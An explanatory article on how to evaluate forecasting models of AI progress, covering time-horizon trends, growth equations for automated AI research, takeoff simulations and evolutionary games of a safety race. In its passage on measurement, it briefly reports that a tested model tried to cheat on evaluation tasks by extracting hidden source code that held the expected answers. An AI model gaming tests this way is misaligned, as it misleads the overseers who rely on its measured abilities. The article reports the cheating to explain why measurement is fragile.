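# How to judge mathematical models of long-run AI development when there is little data to test them

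## What these models are, what they are used for, and why they are hard to test

Mathematical models of AI development are equations, or computer programs built from equations and rules, that describe how AI systems' abilities change over years or decades. Researchers use them to estimate when AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level), how fast it would improve afterwards, and how rival developers might behave along the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, observes that these models increasingly shape expectations and investment. It also finds that outsiders have made no systematic attempt to reproduce the influential ones or check their code for errors.

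Models of long-run AI development are harder to test than most models. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow, correct the model and try again, but nobody can do that yet with a model of AI in 2040. Readers have to judge how far to trust such a model by examining its inputs and how it works.

### Variables, structure and parameters

A mathematical model replaces some part of the world with a few quantities and the rules that link them. Take a single quantity, the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time that a skilled human needs for it, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Suppose that it doubles at regular intervals. Then

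*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *H* is the time horizon at time *t*, *H*₀ is the horizon on the day the calculation starts, and *d* is the doubling time. *H* and *t* are the variables. The form of the equation, including the assumption that each doubling takes as long as the one before, is the structure. The doubling time *d* is the model's one parameter: a number that the modeller sets from outside. (The starting value also comes from outside, but it is a measurement of where things stand and carries no assumption about growth.)

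The equation's forecasts are very sensitive to that parameter. In January 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put the horizon of the strongest model it had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over five hours. It also published doubling times of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from five hours, the equation gives a horizon one year later of 18 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 34 hours with the 131-day one and 86 hours with the 89-day one. After three years, the slowest doubling time gives about 240 hours, or six working weeks, and the fastest gives about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years.

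All of that comes from one structure. A model in which each doubling takes less time than the last has a different structure, and so does one in which growth levels off.

### Three kinds of model

Growth equations extend the small example by making the speed of growth depend on other factors. Economists have long used them to model technology, with researchers producing ideas and new ideas becoming harder to find. When the equations are applied to AI, they include a feedback loop, because AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI systems. Whether the loop speeds up progress or lets it fade depends on a ratio called the returns to research effort. Tom Davidson built a well-known model with such a loop in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Sarma and colleagues, its parameters include how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper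 and how fast training gets more efficient. Under a wide range of assumptions, it may take a few years to go from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers.

Evolutionary games come from biology. The modeller specifies a population, a few strategies, the payoff each strategy earns against the others, and a rule by which more successful strategies are copied more often. In the AI version, the population might be laboratories that either take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. The output is a mix of strategies, in which precaution may have spread or died out. Time usually runs in rounds of copying, so the model gives no calendar dates unless someone gives a reason to equate a round with a month or a year.

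Modellers use the remaining kind, simulation with random draws, because nobody knows the right parameters. The modeller gives each parameter a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer draws a value from every range, runs the model, records the date at which AI crosses some threshold, and repeats this thousands of times. If 30 percent of the runs cross the threshold by 2035, the modeller reports a 30 percent probability that AI will cross it by then. Modellers often run growth equations inside such simulations, and Davidson's model also produces a distribution of results.

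Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, also for Open Philanthropy, is the most influential attempt to get a distribution of dates from computing trends. It projected when available computing power would match an amount derived from estimates of the human brain's computation, and its median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who later put updated trends into such models got central estimates around 2030. They add that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what is measured and how. The percentages from a simulation are frequencies of computer runs, and their spread reflects the ranges the modeller chose for inputs such as brain capacity.

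### What a model can be for

It makes little sense to call a model good or bad before somebody has stated its purpose. Methodologists of social simulation, the computer modelling of people and institutions, distinguish seven:

- **Prediction.** The model reliably anticipates well-defined facts that the modeller does not yet know, and does so accurately enough to be useful.
- **Explanation.** It traces a possible chain of causes from a starting situation to an outcome that people have already observed.
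- **Description.** It represents the important features of one particular case, with a documented link to the evidence about that case.
- **Theoretical exposition.** It lets the modeller work out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, whether or not the world contains them.
- **Illustration.** It makes an idea clear through an example, or shows that something is possible.
- **Analogy.** It gives people an informal way of thinking about a different subject.
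- **Social learning.** A group builds or uses it together, and so finds out where its members agree and differ.

A model needs a definite link to observations if it is used for prediction, explanation or description. The other purposes are easier to achieve because they don't require this link, but for the same reason, success at them provides no evidence about the world.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) contains a clear example of prediction. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her reasoning was close to the small equation above, with about five hours at the start and a little less than two doublings a year giving somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of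 about 40. Her forecast could be shown to be wrong because she gave a quantity, a date and a range. By 5 March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

Davidson's model looks more like theoretical exposition. Sarma and colleagues think its main contribution is to make explicit the assumptions behind any claim about the speed of the transition, and to show that people disagree about whether the change will be gradual or sudden largely because they disagree about the pace of automation. This finding about how assumptions connect would hold even if every date taken from the model proved wrong.

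An evolutionary game in which careful laboratories lose out to careless ones can illustrate how that outcome could arise. The economist Thomas Schelling set the precedent for this use of models around 1970, when people assumed that sharp racial segregation in Chicago must result from strong prejudice. His model showed that such segregation could arise even if residents wanted only about 30 percent of their neighbours to be of their own group. It did not establish what had actually happened in Chicago, where strong prejudice may well have been the cause. Similarly, the laboratory game cannot establish what happens among real laboratories until somebody connects its payoffs to them.

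A model used for social learning mainly gives people something to argue over. Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this when they advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for several futures rather than settle on one date. A group that disagrees about AI can run one model with each member's parameter values and see which disagreements change the result. This may be worthwhile because it clarifies the group's opinions, but the group learns nothing new about AI from it.

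A model can serve several purposes, but each use needs its own justification. The most common mistake is to treat a model built to explore assumptions as a prediction. When such a model gives a year for an AI milestone, people remember the year rather than the assumptions.

### Verification, validation and two meanings of calibration

Verification means checking that the mathematics and code do what the modeller says they do. Mistakes of this kind have nothing to do with AI itself. For example, METR keeps its current measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose update log records a correction on 3 March 2026 to a statistical fitting mistake that had affected its results.

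Validation means checking that a model matches the world well enough for a stated use. For example, the constant-doubling equation might be good enough to guess next spring's best time horizon but useless for guessing the best one in 2040.

Calibration means setting parameters so that the model matches chosen data or judgements. If a modeller picks the doubling time that brings the curve closest to METR's measurements, she has calibrated the model.

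Forecast calibration is different from calibrating a model to data, and the shared word causes confusion. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Our modeller could fit her doubling time so well that the curve passes close to every past measurement, then use the model to make a hundred forecasts at 70 percent and find that only forty come true. Her forecasts would be poorly calibrated even though her model was closely calibrated to the data. Someone with no model, and so no parameters to calibrate, could say "70 percent" on instinct a hundred times and be right about seventy times. His forecast calibration would be excellent, at least at that level of confidence.

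It also takes many resolved forecasts to tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Cotra's 60 percent range was 15 to 40 hours. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss such ranges two times in five, so one miss would be little evidence about her calibration. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has a good record on its resolved questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasting the arrival of AGI.

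### Why the evidence is thin

Some kinds of data on AI are not scarce, and the best concern what goes into AI development. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, and specific predicted dates as weak ones. But computing power does not determine capability, which is what most of the models are about.

There is also only one history of AI. Nobody can rerun the years since 2019 with half the chips or twice as many laboratories to see which parts of the trend were accidental. Forecasts can also change that history, because an optimistic forecast can attract money that helps make it true. Gordon Moore made this point about his own law of steadily improving computer chips, which the industry adopted as a schedule to keep up with.

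The existing data series are short, and their data points need careful interpretation, as time horizons show. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures the length of most tasks by the average time of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve relating task length to the system's probability of success, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the system has an estimated 50 percent chance of success on tasks that take these professionals five hours. It does not mean that the system can work unattended for five hours, since it is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes. Nor does it mean that the system can do five hours of an employee's normal work, because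 the human testers lack background knowledge, much like a new hire, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That trend is based on a handful of years and a few dozen models. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The AI systems were the same as before, and most of these differences came from the change of tasks and random variation between runs.

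Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks, also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, an examination in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount, so the test barely distinguished between them. METR's tasks have a similar problem. Only 31 of the 228 would take a human eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 hours to 66, as Cotra notes. It is hard to test a forecast against such a wide interval, since the low end would mean almost no progress since the previous model and the high end is far above the 80th percentile of her forecast for the end of the year. Since May 2026 METR has marked all measurements above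 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Scores also depend on how a model is tested. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 62.7 percent with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Anyone plotting GPT-6 Astra on a trend has to choose between these scores.

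For some of the most important quantities, the figures come from the laboratories themselves. An obvious example is how much AI already speeds up AI research, which growth equations depend on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest that outsiders have come to measuring this at a leading company. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of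 the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details could help others go faster.

Staff impressions are no substitute for measurement. Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure need not match the one for the pace of model improvement, since individual productivity is a different quantity. Still, Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent.

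Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmark horizons suggest, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on figures the two companies released. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published equally detailed figures. How much outsiders can learn about real research work depends on what each company decides to release.

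Finally, many of these models are about an event that has not occurred and that people describe in different ways. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 in questions about machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 in questions about the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. A modeller therefore needs to decide which of these events the model is about before comparing its result with expert opinion.

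## Growth equations in which AI speeds up AI research

Most growth models of AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to an economy's stock of ideas. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to AI software, in a scenario where AI systems do all the research that improves AI systems while the developer's stock of chips stays the same.

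### The Jones equation

The equation gives the speed at which software improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software. Researchers have not settled on the best way to measure it, but a common measure is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. By this measure, *A* doubles when the computation needed halves. *E* is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

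The parameter λ (lambda) determines how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the team increases progress by only about 41 percent, because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The parameter β (beta) determines how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

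(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve. If β is 0, past success does not affect the growth rate. Chan and colleagues point out that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate, which corresponds to a β above 0.

Suppose that humans do all the research and that their number doubles at regular intervals. Software grows at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *E*. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of effort produces two doublings of software quality in the long run.

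### What changes under full automation

With human researchers, *E* depends on hiring. With automated ones, it depends on *A*. Better software might make AI systems cheaper to run, so that a developer can run proportionally more of them on the same chips. Or it might make them cheaper to train, so that the developer gets more capable researchers instead of more numerous ones. In the case of cheaper training, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to *A*, and they admit that this is questionable. Both cases then give

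*E* = *kA*

where *k* is a fixed number. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × (*kA*)^λ = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. It falls if β is larger and stays constant if the two are equal. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling of *A* takes 4.5 months. The values in its last row come from Chan and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

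| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 23 percent longer | nearly 9 years |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | the same | about 40 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24 percent shorter | about 17 months |

Software keeps improving even in the first row, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion in this model if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this point to dispute the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion.

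### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

The last row of the table is the worked example from Chan and colleagues' supplement. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

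For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly better software alone now halves the computation needed for training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. To raise the growth rate tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which lets them add up the doublings with a standard formula:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

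By then, what would have been a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

But the doublings do not stop at nine. Because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

So the model implies that software quality becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold speed-up. The equation produces such a finite-time singularity whenever *r* stays above 1. In the exact solution, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left until the singularity, so it is ten times its initial value when a tenth of the original 19 months remains, and a hundred times when a hundredth remains.

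People who use the equation don't take that date as a forecast. Chan and colleagues write that such models break down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits, though they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Their claim is about the earlier part of the curve, where progress gets much faster but stays finite.

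It is hard to say where that earlier part ends. The 17 months and the 19 months come from the same curve, and nothing in the equation marks a point between them where it stops applying. The supplement warns that economists have only checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year. In the example, software quality starts growing more than sixfold a year, so the equation is far outside its tested range from the first day. By month 17, *A* doubles about every two weeks, although a single training run can currently take three months or more.

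Cunningham and colleagues deal with the problem by distinguishing an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They are mainly interested in the second. Such acceleration can occur for a time and then end, because λ and β may change. On this reading, an *r* above 1 means that the growth rate is currently rising, but it can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

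In the example, a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated work would make the gain less than twofold. This high λ affects how quickly progress accelerates more than whether it does. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly depends on the difference between them. Halving both parameters leaves *r* at 1.39 but lengthens the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32, so a good estimate of *r* would still not be enough to date the speed-up.

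The starting pace is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that on the first day of full automation, software improves at the rate it does today. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. A jump of that size would make the first doubling much shorter. But developers achieved today's pace while their computing power was growing rapidly, and the calculation holds computing power fixed.

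### Tasks that AI cannot do

The step from *A* to *E* = *kA* assumes that AI does every research task. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones dropped that assumption in a theoretical model in which machines gradually take over the economy's tasks. Its inputs are the share of tasks that machines do and how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. It produces a path for economic growth and conditions under which growth accelerates or explodes. Cunningham and colleagues regard the paper as the foundation of the economics of self-improving AI.

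Tom Davidson works through a simple case in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Suppose that AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers and total output at least doubles. AI workers may also far outnumber the people they replaced, which would raise output further. But the gain is limited because output needs both halves and humans still do one of them. Under Davidson's best guess at how strong this bottleneck is, even unlimited AI labour on the automated half would multiply output by at most eight.

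If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, it multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and, on his best guess, 1/(1 − *x*)^3. That is 1.25 to about 2 times when AI does a fifth of the tasks, and 4 to 64 times when it does three quarters. The same reasoning applies to research, with research effort in place of output.

The upper limit is finite for any *x* below 1. Suppose AI gets stuck at half of all research tasks, and research effort rises eightfold and then stays there. With λ = 1.40, software progress jumps to about 18 times its old pace. But with β = 1.01, each further doubling of *A* roughly halves the growth rate. After about four doublings, progress is back to its old pace and keeps slowing, so there is no singularity even though *r* is 1.39 throughout.

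Acceleration can therefore continue only if AI keeps automating the remaining tasks fast enough. Davidson and three co-authors worked out the conditions for this in 2026. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite the bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

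Chips may also be a bottleneck, because researchers need them to test ideas. The limited data suggest that software progress alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments remain informative about large systems. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the computation needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process uses less computation, the other accounts for more and more of the total, until further improvements make almost no difference. Some parts of the software also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 percent efficient, its efficiency can only double. In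 such cases, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then slows. Somebody watching the first few months of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson combined these parts in a simulation that also includes hardware and money. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

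Davidson treats this as a distance to cover at some speed. The distance is the required increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on how fast the three factors of effective compute grow: software quality, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Growth equations of Jones's type describe how research spending improves software and hardware. When Davidson fitted them to past data, each doubling of cumulative research spending gave about 5 doublings of computation per dollar, but only about 1.25 doublings of software quality.

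At each step, the simulation then calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks AI can do with that amount. It adds the resulting AI labour to research and to the wider economy, and uses the total to work out the next step's software, hardware and spending. The modeller must also supply the effective compute that full automation requires, the speed at which investment rises once investors notice AI's potential, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The simulation produces paths over time for software, hardware, spending on training, effective compute and GDP.

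Davidson reports how his estimate of the transition's length changed as he added each part of the model. Dividing the distance by a rough speed, with no help from AI, gave about eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raised this to about twelve. Adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy cut it to about five, and drawing the parameters at random from their ranges gave a median of about three. So on his best-guess parameters, the feedback loop makes the transition more than twice as fast. Readers who reject his final number can still use this comparison to see how much of it depends on the loop.

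In the random draws, the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own stated range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years. He adjusted the results using his own judgement because the simulation leaves out certain kinds of sudden progress, as well as delays in training and deploying AI.

He also says that the model can give a date for AI that adds ten trillion dollars a year to world output, but cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion, or whether it will kill everyone if its goals are wrong. The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and running the simulation cannot test this assumption. The research organisation Epoch AI coded the model and put it on a website where visitors can enter their own parameters, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

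### GATE

Epoch AI later built a larger model of its own, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). Its first part turns investment into effective compute, its second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and its third turns automated tasks into economic output, some of which goes back into AI.

The equations for hardware and software have Jones's form, with research spending in place of researchers, but Epoch AI added ceilings. For software quality *S* the growth rate is

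θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ × (log *S*max − log *S*) / (log *S*max − log *S*₀)

where *I* is spending on software research, θ (theta) sets how productive that spending is, and φ (phi) does the job of β. The fraction at the end is 1 at the start, when *S* equals *S*₀, and shrinks to 0 as *S* approaches the highest level possible, *S*max.

A ceiling like this can matter as much as *r* does. Suppose software in the 17-month example could become at most a thousand times better than at the start. With the same fraction added to the equation, the growth rate would peak at about twice its starting value, far short of ten times. If the limit were a million times, the peak would be about 15 times the starting value. The tenfold speed-up therefore depends on a limit that nobody knows and that the simpler equation leaves out.

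*GATE* includes other factors that slow growth. Chips wear out or become obsolete at about 30 percent a year. The cost of adding new ones rises steeply with the speed of expansion, since chip factories take years to build. The model also caps total computing power, based on how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

A user chooses inputs such as the effective compute required for full automation, the returns to research, the ceilings and the bottlenecks between tasks. The program then calculates how an imaginary planner would invest to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. It returns paths for world output, consumption, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI automates.

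Epoch AI presents *GATE* as a tool for exploring scenarios and lists many questions that the model is not suited to answering. Because a single planner makes all the decisions, the model has no wages, prices or interest rates, and it cannot show how competing laboratories would time their releases. In the model, displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good, so it is a poor guide to temporary unemployment. It also omits shortages of training data, which may make automation come too early, and AI's effect on technology in general, which may make economic growth too slow.

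Epoch AI left out that effect partly because of the infinity problem. If AI improved all technology, many parameter values would imply unlimited consumption, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. Leaving it out was reasonable for a first version, but it removes one of the main routes to explosive growth, so a run without such growth is no evidence that it could not happen.

Simulations in *GATE* always reach full automation, because Epoch AI wanted to study its effects. This is true even in an optional setting where the planner is unsure whether AI's progress will stall before it can do every task. A run in which AI takes over all work by some year is therefore not evidence that this will happen.

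### The threshold and what to measure

The most durable product of these models is a condition for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues write it in a form that also covers the period before full automation:

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software quality) > 1

Each response is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in the other quantity. Under full automation with *E* = *kA*, the two responses multiply to 1, so *r* must be above 1 to meet the condition. Before full automation, *r* usually has to be higher. For example, if 1 percent better software adds only half a percent to research effort, *r* has to be above 2. The condition can stop holding if one of the terms falls, as happens when a bottleneck tightens.

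Cunningham and colleagues restated this condition in measurable terms using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. By their rough estimate, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. They estimated the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9 percent a point, using a productivity figure from Anthropic's staff that they think is too high. They concluded that AI had not crossed the threshold but was probably getting closer. Better data could change both percentages, but the condition holds for any parameter values within this family of models.

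The condition also shows which data would be worth having. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both want AI companies to publish more, and their requests largely overlap:

- how fast software efficiency is improving inside the companies;
- how research spending divides between people, chips for experiments, and running the AI systems that do research;
- what share of technical advances AI systems produce;
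- how much progress depends on experiments, training runs and tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Some of this data is starting to appear. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI systems that do research. They had to guess how large it was, even though OpenAI had announced in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

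## Evolutionary games of a race to build AI

Growth equations treat AI development as one joint effort, and in *GATE* a single planner makes every decision. Real developers compete, and a company that spends months on safety tests may lose its lead to one that skips them. Evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by copying, models how this pressure changes behaviour over time. Han, Pereira and colleagues applied it to AI in *To regulate or not*, a 2019 preprint that became a journal article in 2020, and have extended the work several times since.

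### How an evolutionary game works

The modeller starts with a payoff matrix, a table of what each strategy earns against itself and every other strategy. If teams can be careful or careless, the matrix has four entries, one for each combination of a team's strategy and its rival's.

Next comes a population. Han and colleagues mostly use 100 teams. Each team earns the average of what its strategy gets against all the others. From time to time, a team compares its earnings with those of another team and may copy that team's strategy. If the team itself earns *f*₁ and the other earns *f*₂, it copies with probability

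1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁)))

β is the intensity of selection and is unrelated to the β in the growth equations. When β is 0, teams ignore earnings and copy each other with a probability of 50 percent. When β is 0.1, as in many of the paper's examples, a team copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent, and one that earns 50 more with a probability above 99 percent. It also copies one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27 percent, so bad strategies sometimes spread by chance.

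If teams only copied, the population would eventually become uniform and stay that way, since nobody different would be left to copy. The modeller therefore lets a team occasionally try a random strategy, which is called a mutation. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are very rare, so that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The chance that a single team with strategy 1 takes over a population of *Z* teams, when all the others have strategy 2, is

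ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π e^(−β(*P*₁(*j*) − *P*₂(*j*))))

where *P*₁(*j*) and *P*₂(*j*) are the average payoffs of the two strategies when *j* teams use strategy 1. The product runs over *j* from 1 to *i*, and the sum over *i* from 1 to *Z* − 1. If both strategies always earn the same, every term in the sum is 1 and the chance is 1/*Z*, or 1 percent in a population of 100. Higher payoffs for strategy 1 shrink the terms and raise the chance.

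The output is the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state. Suppose that a lone careless team takes over a careful population one time in 20, and a lone careful team takes over a careless population one time in 100. The population is then five times as likely to leave the careful state as the careless one, so in the long run it is careless five sixths of the time. This figure is an average over an endless sequence of copying and mutation. It is not the share of real laboratories that will be careless, or the probability that all of them will be careless in a particular year.

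### The race

In Han and colleagues' model, two teams compete to dominate some field through AI. The first to complete *W* development steps wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together share it. A safe team takes precautions and completes one step per round, while an unsafe team skips them and completes *s* > 1 steps per round, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. But a team that never takes precautions has a probability *p*ᵣ of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned.

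In each round, teams also divide a smaller benefit *b* from their existing AI products in proportion to their speed, and safe teams pay a cost *c* for their precautions. If an unsafe team is found out, it earns nothing in that round. In the main examples, *B* is 10,000, *W* is 100, *s* is 1.5, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1.

A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts out safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round.

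With these numbers the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than *b* or *c*, so one can ignore the smaller amounts at first. The payoffs per round are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | *B*/(2*W*) | 0 |
| Unsafe team | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *sB*/(2*W*) |

Two safe teams finish together and each get half the prize. A safe team that meets an unsafe one loses and gets nothing. The *s* in the bottom row comes from dividing the prize by the smaller number of rounds unsafe teams need. Finishing early therefore raises a team's payoff even when its rival finishes just as early. If the payoffs were totals per race instead, universal safety would be better at any disaster probability above zero.

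### When safety pays and when it spreads

Teams earn more if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *sB*/(2*W*)

The prize and the number of rounds cancel out, which leaves

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

That does not tell us which behaviour spreads. In a large population, a lone safe team is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the other way round if safe teams earn more when the population is evenly split. Game theorists call this risk dominance. In an even split, a safe team meets another safe team half the time and an unsafe one the other half, so it earns *B*/(4*W*) on average. An unsafe team wins the whole prize in half its races and shares it in the other half, which gives (1 − *p*ᵣ) × 3*sB*/(4*W*). Safety therefore spreads by imitation only when

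*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Both results match the paper. With *s* = 1.5, safety becomes better for all teams at a disaster probability of about 0.33, but imitation favours it only above about 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. Below it is the innovation zone, where skipping precautions both pays and spreads, and above it is the compliance zone, where safety does. Here is one example from each zone, with payoffs per round:

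| Disaster probability | Each team if both are safe | Each team if both are unsafe | An unsafe team against a safe one | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Compliance |

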